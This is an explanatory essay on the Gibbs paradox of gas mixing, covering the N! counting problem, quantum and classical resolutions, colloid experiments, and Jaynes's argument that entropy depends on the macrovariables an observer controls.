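# The Gibbs paradox and Jaynes's reading of entropy as observer-relative information

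## What did Gibbs find puzzling about mixing two gases?

The Gibbs paradox is a puzzle about what happens to entropy when gases mix. When two different gases at the same temperature and pressure mix, the entropy rises by an amount that does not depend on how different they are, but when two portions of the same gas mix, it does not rise at all. The American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs described this in 1876 in *Equilibrium of Heterogeneous Substances*, a book-length memoir on chemical equilibrium. Physicists and philosophers still disagree about parts of the paradox, partly because several questions share the name and partly because the answers depend on what one takes entropy to be.

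### What entropy is

The microstate of a gas is the position and velocity of every molecule in it. Nobody can measure this for 10²⁴ molecules, so experimenters work with a few macrovariables, which are large-scale quantities such as volume, pressure and temperature. The values of the chosen macrovariables define the macrostate of the gas, and very many microstates fit any one macrostate.

The German physicist Rudolf Clausius introduced entropy in 1865 without reference to molecules. He defined the change in a body's entropy between two states as the sum, along a reversible path, of each amount of heat that flows into the body divided by the absolute temperature at which it flows. A reversible process is so slow that it can run backwards and leave both the system's macrostate and its surroundings as they were. McGlynn (2025), in *Reminder of Jaynes’ views on two key issues of Gibbsian statistical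 mechanics*, points out that this definition gives only differences in entropy and covers only closed systems, which no particles enter or leave. For an irreversible change, such as a gas rushing into a vacuum, one calculates the sum along a reversible path between the same two end states.

Ludwig Boltzmann tied entropy to molecules with a formula now written S = k log W, where k is a constant and W is the number of microstates that fit the macrostate. In a classical gas, positions and velocities vary continuously, so W is a volume in phase space, the abstract space in which each point is one microstate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* therefore treats Boltzmann's entropy as a property of the macrostate. Claude Shannon's measure of missing information, −Σ p log p over the probabilities p of the possible states, equals log W when all W states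 are equally likely. Baez (2024) can therefore describe entropy as the information we lack about a situation but could in principle learn.

### The box with a partition

A partition divides a box of volume V. The left side holds n₁ moles of one ideal gas in volume V₁, and the right side holds n₂ moles of another in volume V₂, at the same temperature T and pressure. Because the temperature and pressure are equal, each gas's share of the volume equals its share of the molecules. For the gas on the left, this share is f = V₁/V = n₁/n, where n is the total number of moles. The partition is then removed, and the gases are left to mix.

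The molecules of ideal gases exert no forces on one another, and Gibbs's rule for such mixtures was that "every gas is as a vacuum to every other gas." Mixing therefore amounts to two separate expansions, each gas going from its own compartment into the whole box. To get the entropy change of the left-hand gas, let it expand slowly against a piston at constant temperature. The energy of an ideal gas depends only on its temperature, so the heat it takes in equals the work it does, which is n₁RT ln(V/V₁), where R is the molar gas constant. Dividing by T gives n₁R ln(V/V₁), or −nRf ln f. The right-hand gas contributes −nR(1−f) ln(1−f) by the same steps, and the entropy of mixing is

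ΔS = −nR[f ln f + (1−f) ln(1−f)].

Boltzmann's definition gives the same result. Each left-hand molecule has V/V₁ times as much room as before, so W is multiplied by that factor once for every molecule, and k times the logarithm of the total factor is again n₁R ln(V/V₁).

With one mole of each gas, n is 2 and f is ½, so the formula gives 2R ln 2. NIST's *2022 CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Constants of Physics and Chemistry* (2024) gives R as 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin, so the increase is about 11.5 J/K. The increase is the same for helium and argon as for any two gases that a chemist can barely tell apart, because the formula depends only on the amounts. In Shannon's terms, the increase is one bit per molecule, because before the partition came out you could tell from a molecule's kind which half of the box it was in, and afterwards you can't.

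Letting two different gases mix freely wastes work. A semipermeable membrane is a wall that lets one gas through and stops another. Boltzmann brought such walls into the theory of gas mixing in 1878 and called them fictional, but in 1883 Max Planck gave a real example, glowing platinum, which lets hydrogen through but not nitrogen. *The Gibbs Paradox*, Darrigol's (2018) history of the problem, describes how the Leipzig mathematician Carl Neumann used such walls in 1891. A cylinder holds the mixture between two sliding pistons, each permeable to one of the gases. Pushing the pistons slowly from the ends to the middle separates the gases, one on each side. Only the gas that a piston blocks resists its motion, so separating the gases takes 2RT ln 2 of work, about 3.5 kilojoules at 300 K. Run backwards, the same device delivers that much work while the gases mix, but simply pulling out a partition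 between them delivers none.

Lord Rayleigh had found this amount of work in 1875 by other methods, including condensing steam out of a mixture with hydrogen and absorbing carbon dioxide in quicklime. Every reversible method must give the same amount. If two methods differed, one could separate the gases by the method that needs less work, mix them by the method that yields more, and repeat the cycle to draw unlimited work from surroundings at a single temperature, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids.

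If both sides hold the same gas, the entropy of mixing is zero. Molecules still cross when the partition is removed, but the pressure, temperature and composition stay the same everywhere. Van Lith (2018) notes in *The Gibbs Paradox* that sliding the partition back restores the initial thermodynamic state without increasing entropy. Neumann's cylinder does not work here, because no membrane can both let a gas through and stop it.

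### Gibbs's discussion of 1876

Gibbs, who did not call any of this a paradox, began by asking what people mean by restoring the original state. He found that they mean different things depending on whether the mixed gases are different or identical.

When two different gases mix, the entropy rises, which means that someone could separate them and return each to its old volume and temperature, but only by changing something outside the box, for instance by letting heat pass from a warmer body to a colder one. When two masses of the same gas mix, we call the entropy unchanged "because we do not recognize any difference in the substance of the two masses." This does not mean that someone could return the molecules to their original sides without changing anything outside the box. Gibbs writes that in this case "the separation of the gases is entirely impossible." The original state here means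 any state with the same "sensible properties" as the first, whatever its microstate, and the mixed gas already has those properties.

That explains why the two cases differ, but the size of the increase still bothered Gibbs. The gas laws don't limit how alike two different gases can be, yet the entropy increase would be the same however alike they were.

Gibbs then imagined two gases that match in every property that matters while they are gases, whether pure or mixed, and differ only in how strongly their atoms attract the atoms of a third substance, which is absent from the box. When these gases mix, the entropy rises, because a chemist with a supply of the third substance could separate them again. Yet every molecule might move exactly as it would have if the box had held a single gas throughout, in which case the entropy would not have risen. Energy is different, because two boxes whose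 molecules have the same masses, forces, positions and velocities hold the same energy, regardless of how their contents would behave with a third substance. In Gibbs's words, "entropy stands strongly contrasted with energy." Darrigol concludes that entropy cannot depend on the molecular dynamics of the two mixed gases alone.

In a single gas, the laws of motion allow all the molecules that started on the left to return there at the same moment. The two imagined gases move in the same way, so the same return is possible for them, and it would lower the entropy with no compensating change elsewhere. Gibbs therefore ended the passage with a remark that became famous: "the impossibility of an uncompensated decrease of entropy seems to be reduced to improbability." Boltzmann later used the sentence as the motto for the second volume of his lectures on gas theory.

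Darrigol finds it unclear how this bears on the puzzle. The molecular picture immediately suggests that any two gases might unmix by chance, and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) had already calculated in 1874 how likely the oxygen and nitrogen in a vessel of air are to end up in separate parts of it. Neither his calculation nor the conclusion that gases might unmix requires the gases to be nearly alike. Darrigol thinks Gibbs failed to distinguish between what an experimenter can do, what the abstract theory of entropy requires, and what the molecules are doing. Jaynes (1992), whose essay *The Gibbs Paradox* treats entropy as belonging to the description of a system, views the passage far more favorably. He finds the argument simple once one gets through Gibbs's prose: if like molecules can separate by chance, unlike ones can do so just as easily.

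Jaynes's paraphrase makes the remark follow from what comes before it, but it does not answer Darrigol, because the remark is about how strictly the second law holds. With a mole on each side, the chance of finding every molecule back in its starting half at a given moment is ½ multiplied by itself about 1.2 × 10²⁴ times, whether the box holds two gases or one. That chance therefore cannot explain why the entropy rises by 11.5 J/K with two gases and not at all with one.

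### Maxwell's version and the name

James Clerk Maxwell, one of the few who received Gibbs's memoir directly, took up the problem in 1877 in his article "Diffusion" for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He wrote in terms of dissipated energy, the work that a process could have delivered but didn't. He observed that the molecules intermingle in the same irregular way whether the gases are the same or different, but that work is lost only if a reversible process could have separated them. He also argued that calling two gases the same means only that no known reaction distinguishes them. If chemists later discovered a difference and a way to exploit it, mixing the gases would turn out to dissipate energy, although everyone had thought it didn't.

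Maxwell concluded, in the passage that Darrigol quotes, that "the idea of dissipation of energy depends on the extent of our knowledge." He compared the agitation of molecules to a neatly written memorandum-book, which looks hopelessly confused to any reader except its owner, who understands it, but not to someone who cannot read. Similarly, a being that could make no use of nature's energies would have no notion of dissipation, and neither would one that could follow every molecule and seize it at the right moment. Only beings that can get hold of some energy but not the rest have a use for the idea.

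Maxwell's subjective conclusion goes further than Gibbs, who wrote about sensible properties and what could be separated but did not mention minds, and further than Maxwell's own example requires. If chemists "recognise" an old process as a case of dissipation, the natural reading is that the process had always wasted work and they hadn't noticed. Saunders (2018), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, accepts that the entropy of mixing depends on which other processes are possible as well as on the actual mixing, but doubts that this supports Maxwell's conclusion.

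The word "paradox" came later. In 1891 Neumann expressed some mistrust of the mixing formula because it seemed to give an increase in entropy even for two masses of the same gas. The French physicist Pierre Duhem, replying in 1892, called this a paradox, the first use of the word in this connection that Darrigol has found. Duhem did not think it a deep one, because the notion of a mixture applies only to different gases and the formula should therefore not be applied to a single gas. Otto Wiedeburg, who often gets the credit for the name, used it in the title of an article in 1894.

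### Three questions under one name

Gibbs took it for granted that mixing two samples of the same gas leaves the entropy unchanged. He was puzzled that the entropy increase is the same for any two different gases. Neumann instead asked how the theory accounts for the lack of change when the gases are the same. Saunders sorts the later literature into three puzzles.

Gibbs himself raised the puzzle of discontinuity. The entropy of mixing two different gases stays at 2R ln 2 however similar they are, but drops to zero when they are identical. Some physicists still try to remove this drop. *Resolving the Gibbs Paradox through Local Free Space and Collision Potential* (2026) derives an entropy of mixing that depends on the physical properties of the gases and shrinks to zero as they converge. Neumann's cylinder is the obstacle for any such proposal, because it yields the full 2RT ln 2 of work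 however slight the difference between the gases, as long as they are ideal and a membrane can separate them.

The extensivity puzzle arises from counting microstates. Chemists treat entropy as extensive, meaning that it doubles when the amount of gas and its volume both double. But if each of N molecules can be anywhere in a volume V, the number of microstates W is proportional to V^N, and the entropy k ln W contains the term Nk ln V. When N and V both double, this term more than doubles. The excess is 2Nk ln 2, which equals the entropy of mixing for two different gases, even though only one gas is present. Dividing W by N!, the number of ways to order N molecules, removes the excess, but what justifies this division in classical physics is disputed.

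The microrealism puzzle, as Saunders calls it, is how the motion of the molecules can raise the entropy when the two sides of the box hold different gases but not when they hold the same gas. When the partition comes out, molecules really do cross the box in both cases, and if the two gases are very similar, they do so in much the same way.

The answer to one of these puzzles can conflict with the answer to another. Van Lith observes that Gibbs's sudden drop returns if the counting is made to give zero entropy of mixing for a single gas. Someone could answer the microrealism puzzle by holding that a single gas does gain entropy on mixing, which leaves no drop to explain, but they would have to give up extensive entropy.

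## Why does mixing a gas with itself add no entropy, and does the answer need quantum mechanics?

### The factor that removes the excess

Suppose a box holds 2N molecules of argon, N on each side of a partition, and each side has volume V. If every molecule carries a label, the number of microstates W is proportional to V^(2N) with the partition in and to (2V)^(2N) with it out, so removing the partition raises k ln W by 2Nk ln 2. This k ln W can't be the thermodynamic entropy, because sliding the partition back would then lower the entropy with no compensating rise anywhere, which the second law forbids.

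The usual repair is to divide W by N! for every body of N like molecules:

before: (V^N / N!) × (V^N / N!)

after: (2V)^(2N) / (2N)!

The second count exceeds the first by a factor of 2^(2N)(N!)²/(2N)!. Stirling's approximation, N! ≈ √(2πN)(N/e)^N, reduces this to √(πN), so the entropy rises by only ½k ln(πN). For N equal to Avogadro's number, 6.02 × 10²³, that is about 28k, or 4 × 10⁻²² J/K, far too little to measure. If the two sides hold different gases, the divisor is N! × N! both before and after, so it cancels and the entropy rises by the full 2Nk ln 2.

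The leftover 28k arises because removing the partition lets the number of molecules on the left, previously fixed at N, fluctuate. It fluctuates by several hundred billion, and the chance of finding exactly N there at a given moment is 1/√(πN), about one in 1.4 trillion. *The “Real” Gibbs Paradox and a Composition-Based Resolution* (Paillusson, 2023) derives the exact term and calls it the partitioning entropy. It is positive for any kind of particle, but it grows only as ln N, while ordinary entropies grow as N.

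### The quantum answer

Most textbooks use quantum mechanics to justify dividing by N!. In quantum mechanics, swapping two identical particles does not produce a new microstate, so a count that treats the particles as labelled includes nearly every microstate N! times.

To count microstates properly, Saunders divides the states open to a single particle into C cells, whose size depends on Planck's constant. A microstate is a list of how many particles each cell holds. Each list for N particles can be drawn as a row of N crosses for the particles and C − 1 bars separating the cells. There are (N + C − 1)!/[N!(C − 1)!] different rows, and therefore that many microstates.

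For 2 particles in 1,000 cells, this formula gives 500,500 microstates. The labelled count is 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000, and dividing it by 2! gives 500,000. The discrepancy of 500 comes from the 1,000 arrangements with both particles in one cell. The labelled count includes each of these only once, so halving it leaves out 500 of them. (The quantum figure is for bosons, which can share a cell. Fermions can't, which leaves 499,500.)

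In an ordinary gas, atoms rarely share a cell. Helium at room temperature and atmospheric pressure has roughly 300,000 cells per atom, so the quantum count and the N! division agree almost exactly. In a cold, dense gas they differ measurably, and the quantum count is correct.

In 1912, Hugo Tetrode still had to insert the N! into his quantum formula for the entropy of a gas. Darrigol describes how that changed in 1924, when Einstein applied Satyendra Nath Bose's way of counting light quanta to a gas and k ln W came out extensive with no added factor.

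In his Dublin lectures of 1944, Erwin Schrödinger drew the stronger conclusion that no real diffusion takes place within a single gas, because exchange between like particles "is not a real event." Saunders asks what exchange has to do with diffusion, and notes that physicists have no agreed account of how a quantum gas diffuses. Darrigol objects that joining the two halves does make more microstates accessible. For a dilute gas, his formula gives an increase by a factor of √(πN), the same as in the classical calculation. Schrödinger counted the states correctly, but this doesn't show that the molecules stay put.

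### Gibbs's generic phases

The division by N! is older than quantum mechanics. In *Elementary Principles in Statistical Mechanics* (1902), Gibbs distinguished "specific phases," which are microstates of labelled particles, from "generic phases," which treat microstates that differ only by swapping like particles as the same. Counting generic phases means dividing the number of specific phases by N!.

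Gibbs treated the choice as a matter of convenience. On the last pages of the book, he imagined opening a valve between two masses of the same fluid. He wrote that we do not regard this as changing the entropy, so entropy must be defined by generic phases. Saunders points out that this argument chooses a way of counting because it gives the right answer. Darrigol recounts a better reason that Gibbs had. Gibbs had proved that two bodies of gas that exchange molecules are in equilibrium when they have the same chemical potential, the quantity that determines which way molecules flow. The proof works only for generic phases, because a labelled molecule doesn't stay in the vessel where it began.

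The standard objection is that classical particles can always be told apart by their paths. The physicist Abraham Pais illustrated it with two identical balls on a table. If someone swaps them while your eyes are shut, you can't tell, but the person who moved them knows. Saunders accepts that the swap happened but denies that it leaves the pair in a new state, because the same two places hold balls with the same properties and only the history is different. Two quantum particles of the same kind can also follow separate paths if they stay far apart, yet swapping them still makes no new state.

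Removing the partition from the box therefore opens new paths but adds hardly any new microstates. If molecules cross in both directions and leave N on each side, the gas is in a state it could have been in before. The only new states are those with unequal numbers on the two sides, and they account for the 28k increase in entropy.

McGlynn is suspicious of the whole approach, because a correct treatment of identical particles gives Bose's count, not the classical count divided by N!. But the two counts differ only because particles can share cells of finite size. In classical phase space, the states in which two particles are at exactly the same point have zero total volume. Every other microstate appears exactly N! times in the labelled count, so dividing by N! is exact. Generic phases are therefore a consistent way to do classical physics. Classical mechanics doesn't require them, though,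 because at fixed N the labels don't change any prediction.

### Letting molecules come and go

Paul Ehrenfest disliked the N! division and said that, despite sincere efforts, he could not understand Planck's justification for it. The claim that a gas's entropy doubles when its amount doubles compares two different amounts of gas, and he asked what reversible process leads from one to the other. In 1920 he and Viktor Trkal answered with a mixture of reacting gases, in which the numbers of molecules change reversibly as atoms combine and separate. Counting the ways to distribute labelled atoms among the molecules produces the factorials automatically. Planck replied that a calculated quantity need only agree with measurement in processes that really occur, but Einstein sided with Ehrenfest.

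Nicolaas van Kampen gave a simpler version in 1984, with a reservoir in place of the chemistry. Connect a vessel of volume V to a much larger one of volume V*, and let M labelled molecules of one gas move freely between them. When N are in the vessel and N* in the reservoir, any N of the M could be the ones in the vessel, so

W = [M!/(N! N*!)] × V^N × (V*)^(N*).

M never changes, so M! cancels out of every entropy difference, leaving V^N/N! for the vessel. The molecules remain labeled throughout, and the N! comes from counting the ways to choose which of them are in the vessel.

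Gibbs's two compartments, however, are sealed. Saunders notes that if both start out open to a reservoir, molecules can already pass from one to the other before anyone removes the partition. Darrigol thinks the sealed and open cases differ. He finds that for classical gases in sealed vessels, one can consistently assign the full entropy increase of 2Nk ln 2 to mixing a gas with itself, but entropy is then no longer extensive.

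Swendsen (2018), in *Probability, Entropy, and Gibbs’ Paradox(es)*, answers that any real sample has probably exchanged molecules with another system at some time, and that no thermodynamic measurement can determine how large that system was. He therefore counts over all the vessels that might ever exchange particles, wherever they are. The probability that a given molecule is in a given vessel is proportional to the vessel's volume and is the same before and after two samples of one gas mix, so the entropy doesn't change. This seems the right reply for any gas from a supplier's cylinder, since nobody knows which molecules went into which half of the box.

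Zhang (2026), in *Classical Resolution of the Gibbs Paradox from the Equal Probability Principle*, attributes the zero entropy change entirely to that ignorance. Zhang keeps the labels and drops the N! division. We know which molecules are on which side if the two gases are different, but not if they are the same, and there are (2N)!/(N!)² ways to assign 2N labelled molecules equally to the two sides. Before we remove the partition, W is therefore V^(2N) × (2N)!/(N!)². Afterwards it is (2V)^(2N), and the entropy has not changed, because our ignorance of which side each molecule is on has become ignorance of its position.

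Zhang's arithmetic is the same as in earlier solutions, although Zhang presents this one as fundamentally different. Dividing both of Zhang's counts by (2N)!, which is the same before and after, gives the usual N!-corrected counts, including the leftover 28k. Swendsen reports that P. B. Warren had already noted in 1998 the need to sum over such assignments. A drawback of Zhang's version is that the entropies of the two sealed halves add up to 2Nk ln 2 less than the entropy of the box.

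*Resolving the Gibbs Paradox through Local Free Space and Collision Potential* gets an extensive entropy by giving each molecule a volume of V/N instead of V. This also introduces the 1/N! factor, in another form, because (V/N)^N is V^N divided by N^N, and N^N differs from N! mainly by a factor of e^N that has no effect on mixing.

### What Clausius's definition leaves open

Jaynes thinks that people blamed classical mechanics for a gap in the definition of entropy. Clausius's definition covers only closed systems, so it leaves the dependence on N open. For a gas of single atoms, such as argon, it gives

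S = k[N ln V + (3/2)N ln T] + k f(N),

where f(N) can be any function at all. Textbooks treat it as a constant, which it is only while N stays fixed.

Wolfgang Pauli saw that extensivity is then a separate condition. If V and N both grow by a factor q at constant temperature, S must grow by q as well. The term N ln V becomes qN ln(qV), which is qN ln V plus an unwanted qN ln q, and f has to cancel the unwanted part:

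f(qN) = q f(N) − qN ln q.

To solve this, set N = 1, which gives f(q) = q f(1) − q ln q. Since q can be any positive number, rename it N:

f(N) = N f(1) − N ln N.

The entropy is then S = Nk[ln(V/N) + (3/2) ln T + f(1)], which is extensive. Dividing by N! contributes the −N ln N term, because ln N! is approximately N ln N − N.

Jaynes says that one could add an arbitrary function of N to the quantum entropy too. In his view, if Clausius's definition is the only guide, thermodynamics, classical statistics and quantum statistics all allow entropy to be extensive but don't require it. McGlynn goes further and calls it a fluke that quantum statistics gives an extensive entropy.

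Experiment still constrains f(N). When two vessels of volumes V₁ and V₂, holding N₁ and N₂ molecules, share a gas through an open tube, the total entropy is at its maximum at equilibrium. If f(N) is zero, the part that depends on position is k(N₁ ln V₁ + N₂ ln V₂), which is largest when every molecule is in the bigger vessel, but real gases don't behave this way. With −N ln N included for each vessel, the maximum comes where N₁/V₁ = N₂/V₂, so the densities are equal, as observed. Jaynes agrees that the dependence on N has experimental consequences, since chemists rely on it to predict vapour pressures and the outcome of reactions.

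"Fluke" therefore seems too strong. If one counts the microstates of the two joined vessels together, with or without labels on the molecules, equal densities are by far the most likely outcome, and this result doesn't require choosing f(N). McGlynn's point about long-range forces is better. The entropy of a body held together by gravity is not extensive, even though the N! division applies to its particles. So the division alone doesn't guarantee extensivity, which also requires forces that are short-range compared with the size of the body.

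### Particles that are never exactly alike

A colloid is a suspension of small particles in a liquid. In the colloids Swendsen considers, each particle contains about a billion atoms. The particles differ in the number and arrangement of their atoms, and even in which elements they contain, so swapping two of them produces a new microstate, and the quantum argument for dividing by N! does not apply. Yet Swendsen reports that the ideal-gas entropy describes dilute colloids well, and that it needs the factor of 1/N!. The factor is needed because a dilute suspension in the joined vessels spreads to the same concentration in both, whatever the small differences between its particles. Without the N!, the formula would predict that all the particles end up in the larger vessel.

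Michael Cates and Vinothan Manoharan discussed such experiments in a 2015 paper. In the passages that Swendsen quotes, they write that some reasonable-sounding definitions of entropy for distinguishable particles are right and others wrong, and that experiments on colloids can show which. They found "the informatic view" the simplest way to interpret the results, but did not endorse any one definition as correct in general. Paillusson credits the paper with demonstrating experimentally van Kampen's claim that mixing two substances adds no entropy if the experimenter cannot tell them apart.

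Colloids are strong evidence against the view that only quantum mechanics can justify the N!. The quantum explanation could still be right for argon, but anyone who accepts only that explanation needs another for colloids. Swendsen's explanation covers both because it depends only on whether the measurements in use can tell the particles apart. Saunders can also cover both by sorting colloid particles into groups and treating those in a group as indistinguishable, as long as their differences don't affect how the suspension behaves. He suggests colloids as a test case for his approach.

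Whether the entropy is extensive depends on how finely one sorts the particles. Paillusson treats a sample as a random draw from a distribution over kinds of particle. If there are so many kinds that each particle is the only one of its kind, the N! disappears and the entropy is no longer extensive. Sorting the particles into far fewer classes than there are particles makes it extensive again.

Paillusson's example is two glasses of milk from one bottle. They never contain the same fat globules, but both are samples of the same distribution, so pouring them together adds only terms of order ln N to the entropy. When the distributions differ, the entropy of mixing rises smoothly with the difference, up to k ln 2 per particle. For equal amounts of two gases, one 80% oxygen and 20% nitrogen and the other the reverse, it is about 0.19k per molecule. This smooth rise depends on the two samples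 sharing kinds of particle, so two pure gases of different kinds give the full k ln 2 however similar their molecules are.

### The constant that quantum theory supplies

Quantum mechanics does contribute something that the classical arguments leave open, the value of f(1). Classical theory has no natural size for a cell in phase space, and Planck's constant h provides one. For a gas of single atoms of mass m, the result is the Sackur–Tetrode formula, named after Tetrode and the German chemist Otto Sackur:

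S = Nk{ln[(V/N)(2πmkT/h²)^(3/2)] + 5/2}.

Jaynes doubted that quantum theory fixes this value. Under Clausius's definition alone, one can add a further constant αk per molecule, and only experiment can show that α is zero.

Vapour pressure measurements can test for α. An extra entropy of αk per molecule in the vapour, with none added in the liquid, would multiply the predicted pressure by e^α, so an α of 0.1 would raise it by about 11%. The same extra entropy in the liquid would cancel this effect, so the measurements reveal only the difference between vapour and liquid. Jaynes accepted that the formula with α = 0 accounts "fairly well" for a number of measurements, but he asked how accurate they were and how many substances they covered. He was asking for better evidence, and he cited no measurement that requires a different value.

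The value of α does not affect the entropy change when a gas mixes with itself, because α would add 2Nαk to the entropy of 2N molecules with or without a partition between them.

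## How, for Jaynes, can two observers rightly give the same gas different entropies?

The colloid experiments suggest that the right entropy depends on which differences between particles an experimenter can detect. Edwin Jaynes, a physicist at Washington University in St. Louis, showed in the 1950s that the entropies of Boltzmann, Gibbs and Shannon follow from the same logic, as *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* recounts. In a 1992 essay, he argued that Gibbs correctly explained the mixing puzzle in the 1870s, without quantum theory, and that the explanation changes what kind of quantity entropy is.

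### One microstate in two reference classes

Before an experiment, someone has to choose which macrovariables to measure or control, seldom more than four. Entropy is a function of only these variables. Jaynes calls the set of all microstates that fit their values the reference class, and Boltzmann's k log W measures the size of that class. A single microstate has an energy, but it has no entropy until someone chooses its reference class.

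Two experimenters who choose different macrovariables place the same microstate in different classes and so give it different entropies. Neither is wrong, because they predict the results of different manipulations.

Jaynes had held this view for decades. His example in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies* (1965) was a crystal of Rochelle salt, which becomes electrically polarized when squeezed. One set of experiments on the crystal uses temperature and pressure as variables, while another uses temperature, strain and electric polarization. Each set of variables gives its own entropy function, so it is meaningless to ask for "the entropy of the crystal" without naming the variables. Jaynes called entropy "anthropomorphic" for this reason.

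A physical system always has more variables than anyone controls, and if you kept adding them until only one quantum microstate fitted, the entropy would be k log 1, which is zero. So we can't single out a true entropy by taking every variable into account.

### Two kinds of argon

Jaynes worked out an example to show that this view has physical consequences. Chemists today assign zero entropy of mixing to two samples of argon at the same temperature and pressure, and this agrees with every measurement. Suppose argon really comes in two kinds, A1 and A2, identical except that A2 dissolves in Whifnium, an element nobody has discovered yet. Until someone discovers it, nobody can prepare the two kinds separately. Even if pure A1 happened to fill one side of a box and pure A2 the other, no measurement would reveal it. Zero therefore remains the right value for everything chemists can do.

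Once they have Whifnium, they can put one mole of A1 on the left and one mole of A2 on the right, in equal volumes at 300 K, and replace the partition with a Whifnium piston. A2 passes through the piston until its pressure is the same on both sides, so it exerts no net force. A1 can't pass, so it pushes the piston slowly to the far end of the box, doubling its own volume and doing RT ln 2 of work:

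8.314 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 1,730 J, or 1.73 kJ.

A2 spread through the box without doing any work. To get work from A2 as well, Jaynes adds a piston made of Whafnium, another new element, which lets A1 through and stops A2. The pistons start together in the middle and move apart, the reverse of the process in Neumann's cylinder. They do 3.46 kJ of work in total, enough to lift a kilogram about 350 metres. This equals 300 K times the entropy of mixing, 11.5 J/K.

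Chemists who have no pistons, or don't use them, can keep using zero, and their predictions will still be right. Jaynes attributes the new entropy to "our greater knowledge," but adds that this knowledge corresponds exactly to greater control over a new macrovariable, the position of a piston.

The two observers assign different entropies to the gas only before it is mixed. Suppose a microstate specifies which atoms are A1 and which are A2. Before mixing, the informed observer's reference class contains only microstates with all the A1 on the left. The uninformed observer's class also contains every other way of dividing the two kinds between the sides, which makes it larger by a factor of (2N)!/(N!)², or roughly 2^(2N). The uninformed observer therefore gives the unmixed gas about 11.5 J/K more entropy. After mixing, both observers have the same class, so the entropy the informed observer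 assigns rises to the value the uninformed observer has assigned throughout.

Jaynes considered the story only slightly fanciful. The discovery of isotopes, atoms of one element with different masses, closely resembled it, and he found that textbooks gave confused accounts of whether to include the entropy of mixing isotopes.

### Second law trickery

Someone who has the pistons can fool someone who has never heard of them. Jaynes describes two experiments. In both, A1 is on the left, A2 is on the right, and the box is in contact with a large heat bath at 300 K.

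In one experiment, the gases mix freely. No heat flows, and the temperature and pressure stay the same, so the uninformed observer thinks nothing has happened. In the other, the gases push pistons as they mix and do 3.46 kJ of work. The argon's energy doesn't change, so the same amount of heat must flow in from the bath, as a calorimeter would confirm. To the uninformed observer, the argon has ended as it began, while 3.46 kJ of heat from a single bath has turned entirely into work. The total entropy seems to have fallen by 11.5 J/K, which violates the second law. The informed observer adds the 11.5 J/K that the argon gained and finds no change in the total, as expected for a process that could be undone by pushing the pistons back.

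On a second run with the same argon, the pistons would deliver no work, because both kinds already fill the box. The uninformed observer would then have seen two samples behave differently despite matching in every known variable, which is good evidence that a variable is missing. Jaynes advises looking for that variable before making a "sensational announcement."

In 1877 the engineer Samuel Tolver Preston claimed to have found an exception to the second law. As Darrigol relates, Preston imagined oxygen and hydrogen on opposite sides of a porous piston. Hydrogen diffuses through faster, so pressure builds up on the oxygen side and the piston does work, although everything starts at one temperature. Clausius replied that the gases had started apart and ended up mixed, and that the mixing compensated for the heat turned into work. Jaynes's trickster gets work in much the same way, from gases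 whose mixing the victim cannot see.

Jaynes therefore restates the second law to say that nobody can decrease entropy "reproducibly by manipulating the macrovariables" that define the macrostate, though a decrease is possible and not even necessarily improbable. He thinks a trickster could fool anyone who believes a stronger law. Even the informed observer could be fooled by someone who knows that A2 is itself a mixture of two kinds, and that person could be fooled in the same way, without end.

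Jaynes had explained in 1965 why reproducibility matters. Each time an experimenter prepares the initial macrostate, the system starts in a different one of the microstates in the initial reference class. The laws of motion move the region these microstates occupy through phase space, but by Liouville's theorem its volume stays the same. For the experiment to end in the same macrostate every time, that whole region must fit inside the final reference class. The final class must therefore be at least as large as the initial one, so the entropy cannot have fallen.

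The differences in size are enormous. One microcalorie of heat at room temperature changes the entropy by about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ J/K, which multiplies W by e raised to the power 10¹⁵. (Jaynes's 1992 essay gives the power as 10¹⁶, which seems to be a slip.)

The same argument shows why the piston trick does not break the restated law. Only about one in 2^(2N) of the microstates in the uninformed observer's initial class has the two kinds of argon fully separated. Anyone who fills the box from ordinary cylinders will almost always get both kinds spread evenly, and the pistons will yield no work. The trickster had to prepare A1 and A2 separately, which meant controlling a variable that is not on the uninformed observer's list.

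Something similar happens in real experiments. In 1950 Erwin Hahn reported "spin echoes," in which a sample's nuclear spins show no net magnetization but later reliably develop a large one. Earlier radio pulses have left an order in the spins that can't be detected by measuring the magnetization. Jaynes called this a gross violation of any second law that ignores a system's history. His 1965 version of the law therefore applies only to processes that start from complete thermal equilibrium.

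### The largest amount of missing information

The 1992 essay ends with a general definition of entropy. Consider every way of assigning probabilities to the microstates that agrees with the macrovariables. Each assignment leaves a certain amount of information missing, in Shannon's sense. The entropy is k times the largest of these amounts:

S = the greatest value of −k Tr(ρ log ρ), over every ρ that agrees with the macrovariables.

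Here ρ is a density matrix, the quantum counterpart of a list of probabilities, and Tr, the trace, is a sum over states. For an ordinary list of probabilities, the expression becomes −k Σ p log p.

If the macrovariables only narrow the microstate down to W possibilities, the maximum entropy is Boltzmann's k ln W. With four possible microstates, the entropy is k ln 4, and a further macrovariable that rules out two of them reduces it to k ln 2. Using more variables can never raise the maximum, so the informed observer never gives a state a higher entropy than the uninformed one does. Jaynes recovers the usual second law from the fact that removing a physical constraint, such as a partition, can never lower the maximum.

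Jaynes's 1965 paper already contained a special case. Gibbs's canonical distribution, which describes a system in equilibrium with a heat bath, has the most missing information of all probability distributions with the same average energy. Jaynes showed that its entropy changes match those found by Clausius's method. He offered the general definition more tentatively, on the assumption that precise experiments would confirm the constants that quantum statistics gives for the entropy of gases.

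### Was Gibbs's explanation really lost?

Jaynes wrote that Gibbs's explanation "has been lost for 100 years" and that a library search had found no trace of it in any modern work. This goes too far, since Maxwell's 1877 example of two gases that chemists later learn to separate is the same as Jaynes's Whifnium story except for the pistons.

The idea had modern versions too. Darrigol notes that the American physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1941 that entropy depends on the "universe of operations" used to determine it. Van Kampen wrote in 1984 that whether mixing is reversible depends on how discriminating the observer is. McGlynn finds that van Kampen's treatment closely parallels Jaynes's. Both discuss the arbitrary function of N and the anthropomorphic nature of entropy, and use steam tables, the lists of steam's properties that engineers consult, as an example. Jaynes's list of references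 includes none of these three works.

Jaynes had most of the idea by 1965, when he called entropy anthropomorphic, but he did not apply it to the Gibbs paradox. In the same paper, he wrote that the resolution of the paradox by quantum statistics "is well known." In 1992 he regretted having taught students that explanation for most of his career.

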